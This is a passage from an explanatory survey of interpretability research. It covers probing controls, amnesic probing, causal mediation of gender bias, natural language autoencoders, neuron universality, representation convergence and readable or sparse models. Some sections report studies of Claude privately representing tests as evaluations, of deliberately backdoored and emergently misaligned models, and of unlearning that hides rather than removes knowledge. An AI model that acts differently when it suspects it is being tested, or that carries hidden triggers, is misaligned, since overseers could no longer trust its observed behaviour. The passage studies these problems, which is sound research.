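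For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers still contain the information, but much of it comes from the identity of the words and would also be present in an untrained network.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. Here the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond its word vectors, though much less than one would conclude from comparing it with guessing.

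Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights in the same way to test saliency maps. Such checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the original network. Randomising all the weights shows what the network's design contributes, while randomising all but the word vectors shows what the later layers add.

### Encoded but not used

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that information is present. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern in their own results "does not tell us how it is used".

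Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which some property, such as the tense of the verb, was the same in every example. Knowing the tense could not help a network choose an answer, but probes still recovered it from the networks' representations. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word embeddings the networks had started with. Probes also beat chance on properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

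In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting hidden words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it and deleted the directions the probe relied on, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from word vectors. They repeated this with new probes trained on what remained, until linear probes could no longer find the property.

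Deleting hundreds of directions can damage a network whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random ones for comparison. Suppose BERT predicts 90% of hidden words correctly. If accuracy falls to 60% without the part-of-speech directions and to 85% without the random ones, about 25 points of the larger fall come from losing part-of-speech information.

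BERT's predictions depended heavily on parts of speech but less on where phrases begin and end, even though a probe could find those boundaries fairly well. Across the properties tested, a high probing score did not reliably mean that BERT depended on the information. This is the most direct evidence that researchers should not treat a ranking of properties by probe accuracy as a ranking of their importance.

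Amnesic probing removes only what a linear probe can find, and Gonen and Goldberg showed that much can remain after a linear deletion. It can also remove information correlated with the property, so BERT's accuracy may fall even if BERT does not use the property itself.

### Causal mediation analysis

Amnesic probing shows whether a network needs a property, but not which parts of the network pass the information on. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a method from other sciences that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. For instance, a drug might lower the risk of a stroke partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways.

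The researchers gave GPT-2 sentence openings such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, here "he", divided by the probability of the other. They then replaced "nurse" with "man". The total effect is the relative change in y:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

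To find the indirect effect through one neuron z, they ran the model on the "nurse" sentence but set z to the activation it had on the "man" sentence. Everything else started from "nurse":

indirect effect of z = y(nurse, with z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose the probabilities after "nurse" are 0.05 for "he" and 0.20 for "she", so their ratio y is 0.25. After "man" they are 0.40 and 0.04, so y is 10, and the total effect is 10/0.25 − 1 = 39. Changing the one neuron gives probabilities of 0.06 and 0.16, so y is 0.375 and the neuron's indirect effect is 0.375/0.25 − 1 = 0.5. The change raises the ratio by half, which is a small part of the total effect. The researchers averaged these effects over many occupations and sentences, and did the same for attention heads.

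Changing a small share of the attention heads or neurons produced nearly as large a gender effect as changing all of them, and the important heads were mainly in the middle layers. Larger versions of GPT-2 generally showed larger total effects. Some components strengthened the bias and others weakened it, so a component with a large effect is not necessarily one that a developer should remove.

Unlike a gender direction in word vectors, an indirect effect is evidence that the network uses an activation, because changing the activation changes the output. But changing only one component at a time can miss a component's role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which two neurons both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. When the input is 1, changing either neuron to 0 has no effect because the other is still on. Each neuron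 therefore has an indirect effect of zero, although together they determine the output. When the input is 0, changing either neuron to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

The size of an indirect effect is well defined once someone has chosen the sentences and the component. But it does not show that the behaviour is located in that component, because another part of the network might be able to do the same job. Yavuz found such alternatives in real language models.

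### Describing activations in words

All these methods require choosing a property in advance. A probe trained to detect tense measures only tense, and would not show whether the same activations also encoded that the writer was angry. This seriously limits the methods when researchers do not know why a model did something odd. For example, nobody knew which probe to train when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or Arabic during its training.

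*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that describes any activation list in words. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses activations and then rebuilds them, but it uses ordinary text instead of a dictionary of directions.

The system consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one word's activations from a middle-to-late layer, in the place where its prompt would normally have a word embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. With h for the original activations and ĥ for the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences.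 The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because it has never received activations in this form, so the researchers start by training it on summaries. They cut texts off at random points, ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, and train the verbalizer to produce the answer from the activations. They train the reconstructor on the same pairs to produce the activations from the answer. This step brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

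Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lower the reconstructor's error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from its earlier writing style. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two models might have developed a private code in which words no longer had their usual meaning. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

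They also tested whether the descriptions could predict facts known from the context, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A model that read the original text would probably have done well on all these tests, so the tests show that the descriptions improved, but not that they contain anything the text does not.

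Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions made little sense.

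The researchers also checked whether a model represents a conversation as a test of its behaviour without saying so. They examined 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 real evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written answers. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. These changes are in the expected direction, but nobody has an independent record of what the model represents, so the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

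A good reconstruction can come from a false description, because the training objective rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Using the summaries fixed the garbling, but the text can still make false statements in fluent English.

One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such an error may do little harm to reconstruction, because naming the wrong source from the right period still directs the reconstructor to roughly the right activations. Deleting individual true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements were false. Reconstruction improved during training, as measured by FVE, but the rate of false statements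 stayed about the same.

The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activations do not encode. If the activations indicate a medical question and a worried tone, it could add a sick child because such questions often involve one. A linear probe is much less able to add such details. Researchers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for its claims about the model's intentions. These tests therefore cannot fully support the subtitle of Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

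Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes, giving more weight to statements that recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by other means. They did this with the unexpected Russian answers. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. This suggested that training had taught the model to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

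## Do findings about one shared model carry over to others?

Before 2012, a discovery about one group's small network was of little direct use to other researchers, because they didn't use that network. Shared networks such as BERT changed this. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues note in *The MultiBERTs* (2021) that thousands of papers have studied BERT. Most of the researchers downloaded the same few sets of weights, so one group could repeat another's experiment exactly, and groups that disagreed could rule out a difference between their models as the cause. But Sellam and colleagues also point out that a result may be true of the downloaded weights and false of another network trained in the same way.

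### Flaws in a shared model

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe a trend towards homogenization, in which applications increasingly rely on the same components. From the 1990s, different applications used the same learning algorithms, and from about 2010 many also used the same network designs. With BERT and its successors, they began to share the same trained network. By 2021, almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few such networks, and Google's search engine used BERT.

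Both improvements and flaws in a base model can affect every system built on it. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish a base model's intrinsic bias from the harm people experience when they use a system adapted from it. Suppose a base model associates nursing with women. A translation program built on it might call a male nurse "she", and a program that screens CVs might rank men lower for nursing jobs. Studying the base model could reveal the common cause, but only testing each program would show how much harm that program does.

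Fixes to a shared model reach the models adapted from it less reliably than its flaws do. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that nobody can ensure that developers who have already adapted a model will adopt a later fix.

Homogenization could also mean that the same people are treated badly everywhere. If ten employers use unrelated programs that each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given applicant is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same program, the chance is one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more uniform in this way. Sharing a base model is somewhat different because each company may fine-tune the model on its own data, which could make the errors differ.

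### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam and colleagues trained the smaller version of BERT 25 times. Every run used the same model design and training text but a different random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the examples. One run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. On most standard language tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the new copies.

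The copies differed much more in gender bias. The researchers used each copy in a coreference system and tested it on sentences that combined pronouns with 60 occupations. They measured how closely the system's gender associations correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. Accuracy was steady across the copies, at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Depending on which copy they had downloaded, someone could have concluded that BERT's associations barely reflect occupational stereotypes or that they match them closely. Training the coreference system added some of the variation, but BERT's pretraining seed contributed a large part.

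The effect of treating the bias was more consistent across copies than the bias itself. Sellam and colleagues trained each copy further on text in which they had randomly swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she". The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most copies improved.

To check that this wasn't luck, they repeatedly drew random samples of the copies and occupations, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. The probability value, the share of samples in which the difference had the wrong sign, was 0.001. They also compared this treatment with training new copies on swapped text from the start, which gave an average correlation of 0.19. This further improvement looked convincing when they resampled only the copies, with a probability value of 0.005. But the value rose to 0.132 when they also resampled the occupations, so the advantage might depend on which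 60 occupations were in the test.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

If two copies of a network learn the same things, they might also have matching neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for such matches in five copies of a medium-sized GPT-2, each with 98,304 neurons. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one copy, found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

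With so many candidates, some neurons will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among random mixtures

If a neuron's best matches in the other four copies have an average correlation of 0.85, and the best random mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off they describe as having no principled basis. Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2.

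The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to whatever followed a comma, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Some were easier to describe by their effects, such as one that raised the probability of numbers that could be years.

One neuron in the last layer appeared to control how confident the model's predictions were. It added a large amount to the residual stream in directions that the output weights map to nearly zero, so it barely changed the order of the possible next tokens. But the model rescales the residual stream before computing logits, so a large addition shrinks everything else in it. With only two possible tokens, halving a logit gap of 2 lowers the more likely token's probability from 88% to 73%.

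The copies may have learned much the same things even though few of their neurons are universal. One copy might have one neuron for football and one for rugby, while a second copy has one for match reports and one for players' names. Both copies would cover much the same subject, but no neuron in one would closely correspond to a neuron in the other. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformers, autoencoder features matched across seeds better than neurons did, which fits this explanation.

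Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most behaviours. Their result is compatible with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, because a neuron can have one clear function in its own network without having a counterpart elsewhere. But it does mean that a catalogue of neurons from one copy would be a poor guide to the neurons in another.

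General patterns carried over better. In all five copies, neurons that promote particular tokens became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that suppress them became much more common in the final layers. The researchers found largely the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that, in smaller Pythia models, attention heads that look one token back developed consistently across seeds and at similar though not identical times across model sizes.

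The few neurons that recur across models also seem to matter for performance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that ablating their universal neurons significantly increased loss. Over 80% of these neurons were still universal at later stages of training.

### Circuits in other models and other versions of a task

Networks can learn the same task in different ways. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined small networks trained on simple mathematical operations similar to adding hours on a clock. The researchers observed all the mechanisms behind one behaviour only after studying many more models. They recommend checking an explanation in many models before treating it as general.

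A circuit may not even carry over to a different version of the task in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic and completing a sequence, in three language models. A circuit found on one variant explained the other variant in fewer than half of the 136 pairs tested. So when a published circuit fails in a new model, the cause could be either the model or the wording of the test. Researchers can separate the two by first testing the circuit in the original model with the new wording.

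### What fine-tuning preserves

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so there is more reason to expect findings about a base model to hold for its fine-tuned versions than for a copy trained from scratch with a new random seed. Comparison is also easier because a neuron, such as neuron 2,760 in layer 28, keeps its position during fine-tuning, so researchers don't have to search for its counterpart.

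Shone and Dunlap made this neuron-by-neuron comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given known faults. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a hidden trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

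Researchers found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pre-training. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code might rely on neurons that already responded to security flaws in the base model. Descriptions of a base model's neurons are therefore useful for its fine-tuned versions, and in Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Those behaviours were trained in deliberately, though, and the many small changes from ordinary fine-tuning may be harder to trace.

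Shone and Dunlap also studied public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Such "unlearning" lowers a model's score on test questions, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, deleting the gender direction from word embeddings left most of the gender information in place.

*Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* (Wang, 2025) concludes that further training in skills such as reasoning had weakened models' safety behaviour by masking their earlier safety mechanisms without erasing them. Removing neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced harmful responses, while removing random neurons had no effect. A small amount of further training on harmful prompts reactivated the safety mechanisms, and the models kept their reasoning ability.

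These results suggest that claims about what a base model contains are more likely to hold after fine-tuning than claims about how it behaves. Fine-tuning may make a model start or stop refusing dangerous requests, even if the relevant knowledge and mechanisms remain in the weights.

### Convergence between different kinds of network

Changing the seed or fine-tuning a network leaves its design unchanged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim, that deep networks with different designs and training data are converging on similar representations. Huh and colleagues found that as image models and language models grow, their representations become more alike in which items they place close together and which they place far apart. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare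 to Plato's ideal forms.

Researchers can compare an image model with a language model by using captioned pictures. One measure is neighbour overlap. Suppose a collection has 1,000 captioned pictures, including one of a kite. The image model is used to find the ten pictures with representations most similar to the kite picture's, and the language model is used to find the ten captions with representations most similar to the kite caption's. If three of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the overlap is 0.3, compared with about 0.01 for random lists.

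A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), lists the similarity of every pair of items in each model, adjusts each list for that model's average representation, and calculates the cosine between the two lists. Because CKA includes distant items as well as neighbours, two models could have a high neighbour overlap but a low CKA. This could happen if both placed kites close to balloons, but one placed kites closer to bicycles than to soup and the other did the opposite.

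*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether the growing agreement was real by correcting for chance, which can inflate larger models' scores. Neighbour overlap still rose with model size, but most of the rise in CKA disappeared. The paper therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge only on which items are close neighbours.

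The correction is in dispute. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a high score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for choosing the best score can by itself remove the growth in CKA. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) did find convergence in how whole collections of items are connected, but it weakened as the researchers required closer agreement on the distances between items.

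*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) doubts that the usual similarity measures can settle this. Two models might both group pictures of kites together because they represent kites, or because they represent small coloured things in front of the sky. Similarity scores can't distinguish these possibilities unless the test set includes pictures that separate them.

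Two models could agree perfectly on all distances and still have no neurons in common, because a rotation changes the neurons but not the distances. Convergence is a reason to expect a second model to distinguish similar things, but researchers who want to reuse a finding would still have to locate that model's neurons and circuits and train new probes.

### Which models can outsiders study?

Researchers need a model's weights, or its owner's help, to measure or change its activations. Anyone can download models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and smaller research models such as Pythia. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so most published work uses open models. Even at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap used Meta's Llama to study individual neurons.

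The open models differ from the strongest closed ones in ways that could affect the results. The 23 models that inneratom-ai tested had at most 35 billion weights, and the number of neurons needed per token was still rising with size. Nobody can tell from these models whether the rise continues in much larger closed ones. Closed models may also have unpublished designs. testingthewaters notes that outsiders don't know whether the recent neuron methods work on them, although it seems reasonable to expect that some would.

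Researchers have studied a narrow range of designs, even among open models. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of research has covered convolutional image networks and text models based on BERT or GPT. Because most of this research concerns transformers, it seldom shows which findings are specific to them and which apply to neural networks in general.

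Tests across seeds cover an even smaller range, because each seed requires training a separate model. None of the seed comparisons described above used a language model with more than about 410 million weights. This limitation matters most for general claims about how training works. A company checking whether its one released model is safe can study that model directly, regardless of what another seed would have produced.

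Anthropic's interpretability team does this with Claude, and Lindsey reports that the work has helped investigate the model's attacks on real computer systems. Outsiders can read the results but can't repeat the experiments as they could with BERT. Even having the weights would not always be enough, because Anthropic's researchers confirmed the likely cause of Claude's unexpected Russian answers by searching the training data, which outsiders don't have.

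## Could the field have kept transparent models?

Nearly all the methods described so far explain a network after it has been trained. If researchers had kept to models that people can read, they would have needed far fewer of these methods. How much accuracy they would have lost depends mainly on the data. For tables of facts such as age and income, the loss is often close to zero. For photographs and text, nobody has built a readable model that is as accurate as the best pre-trained networks.

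### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of opaque ones with an explanation attached, partly because such explanations are unreliable. When the explanation is a second, readable model that imitates the opaque one, it must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation could replace the original. Even where the two models give the same answer, the explanation may misstate the reasons for it.

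Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its score follows a curve as age rises, a linear model can't reproduce that curve. Even if COMPAS doesn't use race, the linear model may use it to make up part of the difference, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data.

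This objection is strongest against imitations, such as TREPAN's trees and LIME's weighted sums. It has less force against interventions on the original network.

The other part of Rudin's argument is that readable models are often just as accurate when each column of the data already has a clear meaning. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model from records in Broward County, Florida:

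1. Male and aged 18 to 20: predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, more than three prior offences: predict an arrest.
4. Anyone else: predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two models are similarly accurate, both for people who were arrested again and for those who weren't. The short list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

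However, this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant. The task was to predict failures from messy data, including free-text repair notes and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models helped the researchers find problems in the data, which they corrected before retraining. After this process, the most accurate models were small and used meaningful features.

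A 2018 credit-scoring contest gave a similar result. The company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed as well as the opaque ones, and one readable model won a prize.

### How to find a short and accurate model

The older programs for growing decision trees, CART and C4.5, add one split at a time without optimizing the tree as a whole. According to Rudin, the resulting trees might use 200 conditions where five would do. Some readable models may therefore have performed worse than neural networks because the search for them was poor.

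CORELS instead looks for the rule list with the lowest value of:

share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. A three-rule list that is wrong 34% of the time scores 0.37, and a ten-rule list that is wrong 30% of the time scores 0.40, so CORELS would choose the shorter one. Finding the best list is hard in general, but CORELS can rule out most candidates without checking them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

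Another program, RiskSLIM, produces scoring systems whose points a person can add up on paper. Its model for predicting arrests within three years of release has five terms. Someone released at 22 with two earlier arrests gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, so their score is 2 and their risk is 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests and loses one for being at least 40, so their score is 0 and their risk is 26.9%. The risks follow 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so the model is a single neuron with whole-number weights and a bias of −1.

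Rudin also gives a reason why good readable models should be common. The "Rashomon set" contains all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. When this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. The argument is plausible for predicting arrests, because whether someone is arrested depends on many things that court records don't contain. No algorithm can use this missing information, so many different models are about equally accurate.

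Organisations chose opaque models for commercial and staffing reasons as well as for accuracy. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Building a readable model also requires staff who know the subject and can choose sensible features, and many organisations have none. Rudin therefore suggests that governments could forbid opaque models for certain important decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

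### Photographs and text

Rudin's argument is much weaker for data without meaningful columns. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought "major performance gains" in computer vision, where a short list of conditions on pixels makes no sense. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the error rate of the best entry with hand-designed features was about 11 percentage points higher than AlexNet's. A nearly optimal readable model for those photographs may have existed, but nobody had found one.

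The Rashomon argument also gives less reason to expect an equally accurate transparent model for image recognition. People can usually name the object in a photograph, so most of the necessary information is in the pixels. Models can keep improving by using more of it, whereas models that predict future arrests soon reach a limit.

The gap is harder to measure for text because no rule list or scoring system is designed to do the same job. Each of Rudin's readable models is built to answer one question, and experts have to decide what would count as readable for it. GPT-2 and its successors can be used for many tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Keeping the older models would have meant giving up this generality as well as some accuracy.

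### Are simple models easier to understand?

Lipton argues that linear models with very many inputs, long rule lists and deep trees can all be less transparent than a compact neural network, so keeping the older kinds of model would not have guaranteed that people could understand them. Among the models in this history, the pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs is a linear model with 3,780 inputs, while the symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues has only 17 weights and biases.

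Linear models also need more data preparation to compete. A neural network can take raw measurements, such as a patient's hourly temperature, which at least have plain meanings. To reach similar accuracy, a linear model often needs complicated features derived from those measurements. Lipton reports a medical case in which linear models could approach a recurrent network's performance only by giving up inputs that people could understand.

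Even a weight on a clearly named input can mislead. Suppose a model predicts flu from vaccination records, and older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to get flu. If the model leaves out age, it may give vaccination a positive weight, as if vaccination caused flu. Adding age may make the weight negative. A person can read either weight, but has to know which inputs are missing to interpret it.

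Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive. In a readable model, a doctor could find the weight on asthma and object to it.

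Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice such problems in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model, varying the number of features and either showing or hiding the model's workings. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

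This result is compatible with Rudin's experience with the electricity grid. Specialists who spend months on a model have time to question each feature, whereas someone making a quick estimate may struggle to follow the weights and check the answer at the same time. But the result does mean that publishing a simple model doesn't ensure that its users will catch its errors.

### Networks designed to explain themselves

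Some researchers have tried to make part of the network readable while keeping the accuracy of learned features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that produce an explanation with each answer and can be trained end to end by ordinary methods. It groups them by the form of explanation: the contribution of each input, simple functions of the inputs, named concepts, comparison with examples, or logical rules.

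The first kind often resembles a linear model whose weights change with the input:

f(x) = α₁(x)·x₁ + α₂(x)·x₂ + … + constant

If an applicant's debt is 3 and its weight is −2, debt lowers that applicant's score by 6. This explains the final sum exactly. But another network calculates the weights, so the explanation doesn't show why debt has a weight of −2 for this applicant and −0.5 for the next.

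Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of chosen concepts from the input, then use those concepts to predict the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that checks an X-ray for signs such as bone spurs, then uses only those signs to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and get a new prediction. For example, if the network rates bone spurs at 0.9 and gives them a weight of 2, changing the rating to 0 lowers the predicted severity by 1.8.

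Koh and colleagues found that these models made about as many errors as standard networks. The most accurate networks learned to predict the concepts as an extra task without having to rely on them, but they don't allow corrections. People also have to choose the concepts and label examples of each.

The step from pixels to concepts is still an ordinary opaque network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a value labelled "wing colour" may depend on something other than the wing. The evidence comes from explanation methods applied after training, the kind Rudin distrusts, so it casts doubt on the labels but does not prove them wrong.

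Rudin's preferred example for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it finds a head, a throat and feathers that resemble stored examples from that species, and adds up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones researchers had adapted to make them, though harder to train. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned its measure of similarity from data, and that measure has no description in words.

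### Forcing most weights to be zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went further and tried to make the whole computation readable. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

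They tested the models on 20 simple tasks and, for each task, removed everything the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. The circuit for closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark needs only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark.

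Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. For example, two opening brackets among eight tokens give an average of 0.25, but among 80 tokens only 0.025. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism.

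Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, and write that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that, in return, people can understand a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

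### Limiting the number of active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations rather than the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer but lets only the eight most active pass on their output for each token. To test whether the neurons were interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe 100 of them and use each description to predict which texts would activate that neuron. Random guessing would be right half the time.

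| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary one with the same loss, a much smaller overhead than Gao and colleagues had. Its circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons across the 15 individual predictions the researchers examined. But children's stories use simple language, and nobody knows whether the overhead would stay this low for a model trained on the whole web.

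Because the model's neurons are readable, researchers can also use it to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared its directions with what the neurons add to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between each neuron and its closest match was only 0.465. They also trained a smaller ordinary block to imitate a sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. This supports the older view that a shortage of neurons makes each one mix functions, although a block trained to copy a much wider one may behave differently from a network that learns on its own.

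### Steerling-8B

As of December 2026, the largest language model designed to be readable appears to be Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. Guide Labs released it in February and reports training it on 1.35 trillion tokens of text (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Kimi K2.5 has about 125 times as many weights.

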